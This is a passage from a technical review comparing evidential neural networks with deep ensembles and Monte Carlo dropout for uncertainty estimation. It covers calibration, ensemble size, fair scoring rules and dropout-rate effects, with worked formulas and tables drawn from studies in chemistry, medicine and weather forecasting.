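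The improvement is weaker evidence for evidential uncertainty than it first appears. Gruich and colleagues found that a plain average of the same neighbours' measured values, which uses no uncertainty, had a lower error than their method on eleven sets, so much of the gain must come from choosing good neighbours. Unlike a plain average, their method provides an interval, but an ensemble with variance outputs could supply the method with the same aleatoric and epistemic inputs. They did not test that combination.

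### Ensembles of evidential networks

A modeller can combine the two methods by building an ensemble of evidential networks. Khalil, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this on a drug-discovery benchmark in *Combining Bayesian and Evidential Uncertainty Quantification for Improved Bioactivity Modeling*. Their networks predict how strongly a molecule acts on a human protein. The data include two kinds of measurement, xC50 (the concentration that has half the maximum effect) and Kx (the strength of binding). For each kind, they made an easier test with familiar molecular core structures and a harder one with new core structures.

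The study compared 100 ordinary networks, each with a variance output, to a single evidential network and to an ensemble of ten evidential networks. The discard score in the table is the area under the discard-test curve. Lower scores are better, and discarding cases at random gives about 0.95.

| Test | RMSE: 100 ordinary | 1 evidential | 10 evidential | Discard score: 100 ordinary | 1 evidential | 10 evidential |
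|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xC50, familiar structures | 0.728 | 0.682 | 0.646 | 0.825 | 0.907 | 0.900 |
| Kx, familiar structures | 0.595 | 0.624 | 0.573 | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.613 |
| xC50, new structures | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| Kx, new structures | 1.097 | 1.061 | 0.998 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.831 |

The ensemble of ten evidential networks had the lowest error in every test. It also had the best CRPS and the best interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and observations that fall outside them. Khalil and colleagues recommend this ensemble as the default for such work, and the accuracy results strongly support that recommendation.

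It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from the evidential loss, because the benchmark has no ensemble of ten ordinary networks. A single evidential network had a lower error than the 100 ordinary ones in two of the four tests, so the loss or the settings used with it seem to help. Combining ten evidential networks lowered the error by a further 3% to 8%. Khalil and colleagues also ran one evidential network ten times with dropout, but its error was slightly higher than the plain evidential network's in all four tests, so the gain from combining networks apparently depends on training them separately.

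The 100 ordinary networks had the best discard score in three of the four tests, by a wide margin on both xC50 tests. Going from one ordinary network to 100 improved the score on familiar xC50 structures from 0.986 to 0.825, while going from one evidential network to ten improved it only from 0.907 to 0.900.

The likely explanation is that Khalil and colleagues average each of the four outputs $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ across the evidential members, and then put the averages into the usual formulas for the aleatoric and epistemic variances. Neither formula includes the central forecast $\gamma$, so disagreement between the members' forecasts does not affect the uncertainty. If one member forecasts 1 and another forecasts 5, with the same $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the combined forecast is 3 and its uncertainty is the same as if both had forecast 3. The law of total variance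 would add the variance of the two forecasts, which is 4, to the epistemic variance. Including this term would need no further training and might give the evidential ensemble the ranking ability of the ordinary one, but Khalil and colleagues did not try it.

Their calibration scores also leave out disagreement, this time for every method. Each score is a *miscalibration area*, the area between the diagonal and the curve of stated and observed frequencies. On familiar structures, the single evidential network had a smaller area than the ensemble of 100 ordinary networks (0.103 against 0.129 for xC50, and 0.051 against 0.079 for Kx). The ordinary ensemble did better on new xC50 structures (0.031 against 0.049), and there was no clear difference on new Kx structures.

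But Khalil and colleagues computed this score from the aleatoric variance alone, which leaves out the epistemic part, an ensemble's main contribution to the uncertainty. On familiar xC50 structures, the ordinary ensemble's typical predicted standard deviation was 0.47 and its RMSE was 0.73, so including the members' disagreement would have moved the standard deviation toward the RMSE. Including epistemic variance would also have helped the evidential network, which had a predicted standard deviation of 0.41 and an RMSE of 0.68. The published scores do not show which model would have improved more.

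The evidential ensemble needed less computation mostly because it had fewer members. The 100 ordinary networks took 111 hours on a graphics processor and the ten evidential ones took 8.75, but ten ordinary networks would have taken about 11 hours at the same rate. Oddly, a single evidential network took 4.74 hours, more than half as long as the ensemble of ten.

### Recalibration after training

When a model's uncertainties are consistently too small or too large, a modeller can often correct them without retraining. Evidential regression may need correction in either direction. The networks of Gruich and colleagues were mostly overconfident, while *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Molecular Machine Learning* (2025) reports underconfidence in a similar model. That study added an evidential output to a graph neural network for molecules, compared it with an ensemble of ANI networks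 (a standard design for predicting molecular energies), and recalibrated both.

The simplest of its three corrections is standard scaling, which multiplies every stated standard deviation $\sigma_n$ by one constant $s$. If $e_n$ is the error in case $n$ of a held-out set, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is lowest when

$$s^2=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e_n^2}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Suppose four forecasts all have a stated standard deviation of 2, and their errors are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Then $s^2$ is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.375 and $s$ is about 0.61, so the corrected standard deviation is about 1.2.

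*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It fits a non-decreasing curve relating stated to observed frequencies on the held-out set. For example, if the 90% intervals contain 97% of the outcomes, a narrower interval becomes the new 90% interval. The third correction, GP-Normal, uses a Gaussian process to vary the scaling factor between forecasts.

All three do not change the central forecasts, so they cannot make a model more accurate. Standard scaling also leaves the discard curve unchanged, so it cannot help a model that ranks its errors badly. It also cannot correct how an evidential network divides its uncertainty, because multiplying the standard deviation by $s$ multiplies both the aleatoric and epistemic variances by $s^2$ and keeps their ratio the same.

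In the molecular study, recalibration corrected the underconfidence. The improvement also persisted under *adversarial group calibration*, a check that searches the test data for badly calibrated subsets. Chemists often use a network's uncertainty to choose which molecules to simulate next with slow quantum-mechanical methods, so uncertainties that are too large lead them to simulate molecules that the network already predicts well. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Chemical Modeling*, a talk on the same comparison, Garain (2024) points out that recalibration can avoid these redundant calculations and works with any model.

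After recalibration, the evidential network was better at picking out reliable predictions for a standard set of small molecules, while the ensemble was more useful on a harder set of molecular shapes unlike those in training. The two methods also used different network designs, so differences in their results may not come from how they estimate uncertainty.

Recalibration is fitted to held-out data and is known to be fragile when new data differs from that data, as it might in a hospital with a different scanner. Dawood and colleagues therefore chose not to rely on it for their heart scans.

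### Interatomic potentials and language models

Simulations of materials are a harder test of an uncertainty estimate than a fixed test set is. A neural network potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, and a simulation uses the forces to move the atoms. If a prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, the atoms may move into an arrangement for which the network's predictions are even less reliable, and the simulation may end in an impossible structure.

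*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (2023) compares ensembles with three methods that need less computation: deep evidential regression, a network with a variance output, and a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates how unusual an input is. No method was consistently better than the others across several measures of how well uncertainty matched error. The study concludes that single networks cannot yet reliably replace ensembles.

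That conclusion is reasonable for someone who needs one dependable method, but the results do not show that ensembles are better either. If the ranking of methods depends on the score, a modeller who cares about one score might do as well with a single network and would save most of the computation.

Hardly anyone can afford to train several large language models from scratch, so comparisons that use them are set up differently. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts an already trained image or language model into an evidential one. Its baselines include Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs and an ensemble of three models trained on the same data in different random orders. The dropout rate is 0.2 for image models and 0.1 for language models. In the language models, dropout acts only in the LoRA layers, small sets of added weights that adapt a large model to a new task.

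These baselines are practical but fairly weak. Fine-tuned language models that start from the same pretrained weights share most of their learned behavior, including errors, so their predictions will probably differ less than those of networks trained separately from random weights. Dropout in a small set of added weights also leaves most of the model fixed. Beating these baselines would show that an evidential model is a good choice for that amount of compute, but not that it matches a full deep ensemble.

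### Why the results disagree

Dataset size explains less about ensemble performance than the solar-cell result suggests. Ensembles did well on heart diagnosis with 200 training images and on solubility with 902 molecules, but badly on acidity with nearly 7,000. Size seems to matter mainly because networks trained on few examples are more likely to fail, and failed networks make the ensemble worse unless someone removes them.

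Unfamiliar data should be a good test of epistemic uncertainty, but the evidence is limited and does not clearly favour evidential networks. Gruich and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher for molecules with unfamiliar core structures. For CDK2, the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty identified these molecules with an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.55 for Monte Carlo dropout. For BACE1, it scored 0.45, which is worse than chance, while dropout scored 0.68. The evidential network was therefore usually more certain about the unfamiliar BACE1 molecules than the familiar ones. The test did not include deep ensembles. In the Leiden benchmark, the ordinary ensemble ranked its errors much better than a single evidential network on new xC50 structures, and about equally well on new Kx structures.

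Tuning may matter more than either. Schreck and colleagues chose the loss weight $\lambda$ to improve calibration, but most researchers in these other fields did not. Gruich and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.01 for their main results. When they raised it to 0.05 for CDK2, coverage rose from 53% to 81%. With that value, the evidential network would have clearly beaten the ensemble instead of narrowly losing to it. Dawood and colleagues searched values from 0 to 40 but picked the one with the best validation accuracy. For faulty images that was 40, the top of their range, so a larger value might have been better. Khalil and colleagues searched over many settings, including layer sizes, learning rates and dropout rates, but do not list $\lambda$ among them.

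The ensembles received no equivalent adjustment, although standard scaling might have corrected much of their poor coverage in the comparison by Gruich and colleagues. Most of these results therefore compare largely untuned methods, and a modeller who tunes either one should expect smaller differences.

The choice of score changes how methods rank in some studies but not in others. Gruich and colleagues measured calibration by coverage at 90% and by the average gap over several interval sizes, and the same method did best by both scores on all eight sets. In the particle study, the evidential networks were the best at segmentation by the Wasserstein distance but the worst by the ECE. The inputs to a score can matter as much as its formula, as with the Leiden benchmark scores that used only aleatoric uncertainty.

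The table compares a single evidential network with an ensemble of ordinary networks in each case.

| Task | Ensemble members | More accurate | Better calibrated | Recalibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone particles | 5 | Ensemble | Ensemble | Neither |
| Several particles | 5 | Ensemble | Ensemble | Neither |
| Segmentation of particle images | 5 | Ensemble | Ensemble | Neither |
| Faulty heart scans | 10 | Evidential, within chance | Ensemble | Neither |
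| Heart diagnosis | 10 | Ensemble | Ensemble, narrowly | Neither |
| Molecular properties (8 sets) | 5, probably without variance outputs | Ensemble on 5, evidential on 3 | Evidential on 5, ensemble on 3 | Neither |
| Drug activity (4 tests) | 100, with variance outputs | 2 each | Evidential on 2, ensemble on 1, 1 unclear (aleatoric part only) | Only in a supplementary comparison |
| Molecular energies | ANI networks | Not comparable, as the designs differ | Depends on the molecules | Both |

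## How many members an ensemble needs

The ensembles compared so far had between 3 and 100 members. The number needed depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate. Five members usually give a good average forecast. Measuring how much the members disagree about a single case takes more, and measuring the full distribution of their forecasts, including rare values and how one class's probability falls as another's rises, can take hundreds. However, adding members can make calibration worse.

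### The average forecast

For a given input, treat each member's probability of freezing rain as a random draw with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The randomness comes from the starting weights and the order of the training data. The average of $M$ independent draws, $\bar p$, also has mean $\mu$, but its variance is only $v/M$. If $y$ is the outcome (1 for freezing rain, 0 otherwise), the expected squared error is

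$$E\left[(\bar p-y)^2\right]=(\mu-y)^2+\frac{v}{M}.$$

Averaging over all cases gives the expected Brier score for one class:

$$\mathrm{BS}_M=\mathrm{BS}_\infty+\frac{\bar v}{M},$$

where $\mathrm{BS}_\infty$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ over the cases.

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, prove this for weather ensembles, where each member is a simulation that either contains the event or doesn't. Their version allows members to be correlated as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them doesn't change their joint statistics. The same argument works for members that output probabilities, with $v$ equal to half the expected squared difference between two members.

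An ensemble needs far fewer members if each one outputs a probability rather than a yes or no. If each simulation has a 40% chance of containing freezing rain, $v$ is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If networks instead give probabilities that vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, $v$ is about 0.02. Five such networks have about the same excess error as 60 simulations.

By the same formula, each added member lowers the expected score by less than the one before. Going from one member to infinitely many lowers it by $\bar v$, and an ensemble of $M$ members achieves a fraction $1-1/M$ of that improvement. Five members therefore achieve 80% of it, ten achieve 90% and twenty achieve 95%. The task and the type of network affect the size of the total improvement, but not these percentages.

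Results from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fit the formula closely. They trained up to ten networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Brier scores below are sums over the classes, and the last column gives values from a curve with two constants fitted to the data.

| Members | Wrong top choice | NLL | Brier score | $0.2704+0.0466/M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
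| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The curve matches the published Brier score to three decimals at all ten sizes. It levels off at 0.270, so ten members were within 2% of the limit. The formula does not strictly apply to the error rate or the NLL, but both behave similarly. About 88% of their improvement between one and ten members came from the first five. This supports the common choice of five members, and Gillis and Trappenberg also describe five as the point where returns diminish.

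### Comparing ensembles of different sizes

When a 20-member ensemble beats a 5-member one, some of the difference comes from size alone. Ferro and colleagues show how to remove it. For members that output probabilities, the correction is to subtract $s^2/M$ from the squared error in each case, with

$$s^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

The average corrected score over many cases is an unbiased estimate of the score that an infinite ensemble would get. If five members give probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% and the event occurs, the squared error of their mean is 0.36, the sample variance $s^2$ is 0.025, and the corrected score is $0.36 - 0.025/5 = 0.355$. The correction needs at least two members because $s^2$ is undefined for one.

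Meteorologists call such scores *fair*, because the ordinary ones can be best for an overconfident ensemble. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considers an event with a true probability of 25% and members that vote for it independently, each with probability $p$. The expected Brier score is lowest when $p$ is 0 with two members, 17% with four and 21% with eight. A more extreme $p$ reduces the random variation between votes, which adds $p(1-p)/M$ to the score of an ensemble with $M$ members. Tuning a small voting ensemble on the ordinary Brier score will therefore tend to make it overconfident. The corrected score is best at $p = 25\%$ for any ensemble with more than one member.

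The CRPS needs a similar correction. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) gives the ordinary score of an ensemble $x_1,\dots,x_M$ as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_m|x_m-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,l}|x_m-x_l| .$$

The fair version replaces $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$, which rewards spread more. It is flawed as a training loss because, if every member but one equals the observation, the remaining member can take any value without affecting the score. An "almost fair" score mixes the two versions to avoid this.

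The negative log-likelihood (NLL) has the opposite bias. According to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), the uncorrected score favours ensembles with too much spread. This happens because the NLL increases much more when the spread is too small by chance than when it is too large. If the members are drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the outcome, and their mean and variance are used to make a Gaussian forecast, the expected NLL exceeds that of the true distribution by 0.57 with 5 members, 0.06 with 20 and 0.01 with 100. With two or three members it is infinite. NLL and CRPS can therefore rank small ensembles differently even when the underlying models are equally good.

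These corrections assume that additional members would resemble the existing ones. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that the fair CRPS is not fair when the members are not independent draws from one distribution, as can be the case when a network processes them together. *GenCast* (2023), on a machine-learned weather model, reports the ordinary CRPS instead because the forecasts start from a limited set of estimates of the current weather, which a larger ensemble would have to reuse.

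Deep ensembles meet the assumption well, because anyone can train another network from new random weights. For Monte Carlo dropout, the correction estimates the result of infinitely many runs of a single trained network. Cross-validation ensembles meet the assumption less well, because a 21st member of a 20-fold ensemble would need a new division of the data, and using more folds would also give each member more training data.

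Whether to correct the score depends on the decision. A forecaster choosing between five networks and one evidential network should compare ordinary scores, because they measure the forecasts each option would provide. The fair score shows whether training more networks could change the choice. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair versions of the RMSE, CRPS and Brier score to compare forecasting systems of different sizes.

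### The spread in a single case

An ensemble is reliable if the outcome behaves like one more member. Suppose the outcome and the $M$ members are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome varies around the distribution's mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the ensemble mean varies around it with variance $\sigma^2/M$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore

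$$E\left[(y-\bar x)^2\right]=\left(1+\frac1M\right)\sigma^2 .$$

A perfect ensemble of 5 members has a squared error 20% larger than its variance, so it looks underdispersive on a spread–skill diagram. With 20 members, the squared error is 5% larger than the variance.

The choice of divisor can make this worse. The law of total variance, as usually applied to ensembles, divides the squared differences by $M$, but an unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2$ requires dividing by $M-1$. With five members, dividing by $M$ shrinks the expected variance by another 20%, so the squared error appears 50% too large. With 20 members, it appears about 11% too large.

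The effect is smaller when each member also outputs a variance, because only the disagreement between members depends on the ensemble's size. If the aleatoric variance is 3 and the epistemic variance is 1, the squared error with five members is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, which is 5% above the total variance of 4. Schreck and colleagues' Gaussian ensemble had 20 members and mostly aleatoric uncertainty, so its size can explain very little of any lack of spread in the flux forecasts.

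These biases are easy to correct. Random error is harder, because the variance of a few members can be far from $\sigma^2$ in any one case. For Gaussian members, $(M-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $M-1$ and variance $2(M-1)$. The relative standard error of the estimated variance is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}{M-1}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}} .$$

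The table shows how this affects an ensemble that is perfect apart from its size. The interval in the fourth column is the usual Gaussian one, 1.645 estimated standard deviations either side of the mean. The last column gives the chance of ranking two cases in the wrong order when one has twice the true variance of the other.

| Members | Error of estimated variance | Estimate divided by true variance, in 90% of cases | Coverage of a 90% interval | Chance of wrong order |
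|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.18 to 2.37 | 79% | 26% |
| 20 | 32% | 0.53 to 1.59 | 87% | 7% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.78 to 1.24 | 90% | below 0.1% |

The coverage column helps explain the molecular results of Gruich and colleagues, whose five-member ensembles covered between 34% and 84% of the measurements with 90% intervals. If those intervals were Gaussian and came only from the members' disagreement, even a perfect ensemble of that size would have covered just 79% without a correction. Much of the remaining shortfall must have other causes, such as the missing variance outputs.

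Random error also distorts the spread–skill diagram. If the true variance is the same in every case, the estimates from five members will still differ widely, and the analyst will sort the cases into groups with apparently low and high spread. All the groups will have the same error, so the plot will be a flat line instead of a diagonal. If the true variance does differ between cases, the line slopes upwards, but less steeply than it should. An ensemble can therefore seem underconfident about its most uncertain cases and overconfident about its least uncertain ones merely because it has few members.

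An evidential network avoids this source of error because it calculates its variance from a formula instead of estimating it from a sample. The variance can still be wrong, but running the network again would give the same value. An ensemble whose members output variances has some of the same stability. In the example with an aleatoric variance of 3 and an epistemic variance of 1, five members that agree on the aleatoric part estimate the total variance to within about 18%, although their estimate of the epistemic part alone is off by 71%.

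### The full distribution and the number of classes

Some users need more than a mean and a variance. A road service might want to know the worst plausible case, and a small ensemble gives little information about extremes. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it falls outside the range of an ensemble of $M$ members with probability $2/(M+1)$, which is 33% for 5 members and about 10% for 20. Using the lowest and highest members as the ends of a 90% interval therefore requires 19 members.

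Small ensembles can easily miss rare disagreements. If one network in twenty would give freezing rain a high probability in certain conditions, an ensemble of 5 has a 77% chance of containing no such network. The chance is 36% for 20 members and 0.6% for 100.

Despite the suggestion in Schreck and colleagues' preprint, having more classes does not make the spread for any one class harder to estimate. The epistemic variance summed over all classes can even become easier to estimate. If the members' disagreement is Gaussian and spread equally over $d$ independent directions, the relative error of the sum is

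$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d(M-1)}},$$

because chance errors in different directions partly cancel. For five members it falls from 71% with one direction to 41% with three, the most that four precipitation types allow.

The suggestion is right about the *joint* distribution, which describes how the probabilities of different classes change together. Since the probabilities of $K$ classes sum to 1, they can vary in $K-1$ independent directions, but $M$ members can differ in at most $M-1$. Suppose one member gives rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and a second gives 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Together, these forecasts imply that any probability rain loses goes to snow, and that the probabilities of sleet and freezing rain have no uncertainty. More members might show that rain sometimes loses probability to sleet instead.

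Four members are enough to span the three directions in which the probabilities of four precipitation types can vary, so 20 are more than enough. With 1,000 classes, 20 members span at most 19 of 999 directions. They may still be enough if most of the disagreement is between a few similar classes, such as dog breeds. They are too few for users who need the uncertainty for a combination of classes that are rarely confused, or for maps, where every grid point adds another quantity.

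Joint weather forecasts for many places can need large ensembles. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) evaluates such forecasts with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. The score kept improving up to 256 samples, the largest number tested. Part of that improvement is the finite-size effect that a fair score would remove, but the study used the uncorrected energy score because its authors knew of no fair version. A generative model can draw 256 samples from one trained network, whereas a deep ensemble of that size would need 256 training runs.

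### What happens as real ensembles grow

In *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification*, Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024) tested deep ensembles of 2 to 20 members on street photographs. Each network assigned every pixel to a class, such as road or pedestrian, and estimated its distance. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, rose from 74.35% with 2 members to just over 76.25% with 20. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the distance estimates fell from 7.46 to just under 7.15.

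The quality of the uncertainty did not improve significantly beyond 12 members, and Landgraf and colleagues recommend just over ten. This plateau roughly matches the $1/M$ formula, which predicts that 93% of the reduction in squared error between 2 and 20 members occurs by 12.

The spread of 12 members may be inaccurate despite the plateau. Landgraf and colleagues called a pixel uncertain if its uncertainty was above the image's average, then checked how often certain pixels were right and how often wrong pixels were uncertain. Like the discard test, this check does not depend on the scale of the uncertainties. Random error also has little effect on it, because a pixel far above or below the average keeps its label even if its estimated variance is off by 40%.

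Their network that only classified pixels took 18 milliseconds per image, while an ensemble of ten took 668, about 37 times as long. The ensemble had a higher overlap score (78.4% against 77.2%) but the same ECE (0.033). For the network that did both tasks, using ten members almost halved the ECE, from 0.028 to 0.015.

Adding members can reduce accuracy when they share a fixed amount of training time or network capacity. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) summarises earlier findings on three ensemble designs that need less computation. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at different points in its training and works well with 4 to 8 copies, since more copies leave less training time for each. A multi-input multi-output ensemble fits several subnetworks inside one network and usually does best with 3 or 4, because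 more would each have too little capacity. A batch ensemble gives each member small adjustments to a shared set of weights, and 8 members generally did better than 4.

The nominal size can also be misleading when members are too similar. If the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)\times\text{the squared error of one member.}$$

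With $\rho=0.5$, even infinitely many members do no better than two independent ones. The ImageNet results also imply that members share much of their error, because the limit of 0.270 is 85% of a single network's Brier score. Some of that limit, however, is uncertainty that no network could remove.

The evidence on batch ensembles conflicts for this reason. Thuy and Benoit found that batch ensembles matched deep ensembles in accuracy and uncertainty on computer-generated images of industrial parts. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues in which the members made nearly identical predictions and recognised unfamiliar inputs poorly. They also cite a 2025 result by Kirsch that large models may have this problem even without deliberate sharing, so a large ensemble can behave like one with far fewer members. A modeller should check how much the existing networks differ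 before adding more to such an ensemble.

### Why a larger ensemble can be less calibrated

Every additional exchangeable member lowers the expected Brier score or leaves it unchanged, but this does not hold for calibration error. Suppose rain falls on half of all days, and each network gives either a 70% or a 30% chance of rain. Each is perfectly calibrated, and the networks use independent evidence. When two of them both give 70%, it rains on 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the days, but their average is still 70%. When they disagree, their average is 50%, which is correct. Averaging more networks makes the mismatch larger:

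| Members | Share of days right | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 70% | 62% | 0.08 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 84% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.183 |
| 20 | 97% | 58% | 0.39 | 0.178 |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.176 |

The Brier score here is for rain alone, and a coin toss decides ties. An infinite ensemble would be right every day with only 58% confidence. On rainy days, 70% of the members give rain a probability of 70% and the rest give it 30%, which averages to 58%.

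Real networks share training data, so their errors overlap and the effect is much weaker. Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that the direction is still the same. Each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top class, so the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members are calibrated overall, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. The accuracy of an ensemble that outperforms its average member must therefore exceed its confidence.

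This argument concerns only averages over all cases for the top class. A forecast can still be calibrated in the weaker sense that its average probability for each class matches that class's frequency, as in the rain example.

Averaging often improves calibration because ordinary networks start out overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained networks without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. On a set of news articles, the average ECE fell from 0.103 for a single network to 0.029 for eight combined. On small photographs, it fell from 0.058 for one to 0.018 for four. As members are added, an ensemble can go from overconfident to well calibrated to underconfident, so the best size for calibration depends on how overconfident the members are. The heart-diagnosis ensemble of Dawood and colleagues may have become underconfident in this way, since its calibration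 error was nearly all underconfidence.

Something similar happens in regression. Suppose each of five members predicts a variance of 4, which matches its mean squared error on new data, and the members' forecasts have a variance of 1. The average squared difference between the members and their mean is 0.8, so averaging lowers the squared error to 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. But the law of total variance adds this disagreement to the members' variance, giving 4.8, which is 50% too large. The members' variances already include the error from their random starting weights, so the formula counts it twice. The formula works as intended only if each member's variance covers just the noise in the outcome.

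### Recalibrating the combined forecast

The remedy is to calibrate the ensemble's average instead of its members. For class probabilities, the usual tool is *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes forecasts less confident, and one below 1 makes them more confident. In the two-member rain example, applying $T=0.5$ to the average doubles its log-odds. This turns 70% into 84% and leaves 50% unchanged, so the result is perfectly calibrated.

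Wu and Gales tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with ensembles of four kinds of network. The best temperature for the combined forecast was consistently lower than the best temperature for the members. When they scaled each kind of network so that it was calibrated on its own, the averaged forecasts were underconfident. Applying a single temperature after averaging lowered the ECE from 11.6% to 2.2% for the weakest kind of network and from 3.2% to 1.8% for the most accurate. It made no real difference for one kind whose ECE was already 1.6%.

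Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared fitting a separate temperature for each ensemble member with fitting one temperature for the combined forecast. They fitted the temperatures on a held-out 5% of the training data. The table shows the ensemble's ECE.

| Data | Members | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Joint temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
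| News articles (AG News) | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Forest types (Covertype) | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Molecules (NCI1) | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

Separate scaling made the ensemble worse on three of the four datasets. Joint scaling was never worse than separate scaling, but it clearly helped only on the photographs and, by a tiny amount, the forest data. It made the ensemble worse on the molecules. One likely reason is that only about 160 molecules were available to fit the temperature. Another is that Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose the temperature with the lowest NLL, which does not necessarily give the lowest ECE.

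They had more consistent success with joint early stopping. Training normally stops when a network's forecasts for held-out data no longer improve. With joint stopping, it continues until the ensemble's average forecast no longer improves, which takes longer. The individual networks became less calibrated, but the ensemble had a lower error rate and NLL on all four datasets and a lower ECE on three. Temperature scaling then did not significantly improve the results further. Joint stopping adds little computation when the networks train side by side, whereas choosing the weight decay for the whole ensemble requires training a full ensemble for each candidate value. That search gave mixed results. On the forest data, it lowered the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised the ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

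All joint methods need data that no member has trained on, which is a problem for cross-validation ensembles. In a 20-fold ensemble, 19 of the 20 networks have trained on any given case, so the combined forecast will look better on those cases than it would on new ones. In the early-stopping experiments of Fredsgaard and Schmidt, separate held-out sets for each member consistently gave the worst results. As a compromise, they propose that each network share half of its held-out data with one neighbour and half with another, so that the modeller can test the networks in pairs. This helped when they held out a large share of a small dataset. Otherwise, holding out the same 1% to 5% of the data from every member usually worked best.

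The temperature correction also works only for the ensemble size it was fitted to. In the rain example, the temperature that calibrates an ensemble of two would leave an ensemble of twenty badly underconfident, so a modeller who adds members later has to refit it.

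## What the dropout rate changes

Running a Monte Carlo dropout network more times gives a more precise estimate of the spread of its forecasts, but does not widen that spread. The spread depends on the dropout rate and on how the weights adapted to that rate during training.

Dropout limits overfitting during training and creates spread at prediction time. Modellers usually set one rate for both purposes, but the rate that best limits overfitting may produce a spread much larger or smaller than the errors.

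### The spread from one layer

Take a layer whose output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$. Dropout at rate $p$ replaces each $x_i$ with $z_i x_i/(1-p)$, where $z_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The division by $1-p$ is the usual rescaling, which keeps the average output at $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Since $z_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, the rescaled $z_i/(1-p)$ has variance $p/(1-p)$. The units drop out independently, so their variances add up:

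$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2 .$$

| Dropout rate $p$ | Variance factor $p/(1-p)$ | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 |

With the same weights, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation. Adding more runs at 0.1 cannot produce this increase. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw their plots but considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean and the uncertainty.

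The same dropout rate can give very different spreads in different layers. If 100 units each contribute 0.1 to an output of 10, the squared contributions sum to 1, so the standard deviation of the output at a rate of 0.5 is 1. If a single unit contributes the whole 10, the standard deviation is 10.

Training changes the weights, so the table is only half of the story. Suppose the layer learns by minimising squared error. Averaged over the random choice of units, its loss for a case with outcome $y$ is

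$$\Bigl(y-\sum_i w_ix_i\Bigr)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2 .$$

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, derives this for linear regression in slightly different notation. The added term is the prediction variance. A higher dropout rate therefore penalises this variance more heavily during training, and the network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights or spreading the computation across more units.

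For example, let the correct output be 1 and let every unit have an input of 1, with no other penalty on the weights. Minimising the loss gives these outputs:

| Rate in training and prediction | One unit: mean output | Standard deviation | 100 units: mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
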